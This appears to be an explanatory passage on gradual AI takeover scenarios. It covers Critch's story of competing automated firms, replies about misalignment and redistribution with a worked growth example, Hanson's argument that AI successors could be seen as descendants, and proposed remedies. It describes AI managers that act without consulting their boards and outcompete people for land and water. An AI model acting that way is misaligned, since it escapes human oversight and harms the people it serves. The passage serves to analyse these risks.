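One reply is that the systems in this story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. An AI manager that served its shareholders' interests could work just as hard, pay them the profits, and warn them if the water was running out. It could also negotiate limits with other firms' managers, since no firm's shareholders would want to die of thirst. Defenders of the argument answer that a board in a close race may tell its AI manager not to consult it before acting, and that a firm can raise its share price while poisoning the town where its shareholders live.

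A further reply is that a rich automated economy could support people at very little cost. Suppose two firms start with equal capital, and each makes a yearly profit of 10% of its capital. One reinvests everything, while the other gives a tenth of its profit to people and grows by 9% a year. After fifty years, the generous firm's share of their combined capital has fallen from 50% to 39%. If yearly profits were 100% of capital, its share would fall to 7%.

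In both cases people would still receive far more than at the start, because the generous firm keeps growing, to about 74 times its original size even in the slower case. Whether people live well would depend on what they need to buy. Manufactured goods would probably be cheap, but the less generous firm could outbid people for land and water. The reply is therefore much stronger if the law guarantees people some land and water, and if they keep enough power to enforce that guarantee.

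In an essay published beside Brin's, Hanson says people should think of such AI systems as their descendants rather than as rivals. He points out that people have long accepted that their descendants will differ from them, become more powerful and win conflicts with them. His argument is about whether replacement would be bad, not whether it will happen. The comparison is also weaker if the change comes within a lifetime, because few parents would accept their children taking their drinking water.

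Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure, designing more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other, and building AI systems that strongly prefer not to displace people. In one version of his story, countries with loose rules attract the automated firms and their economies boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. A government that wanted to slow the process would therefore need an agreement with other governments, and each would be tempted to break it.
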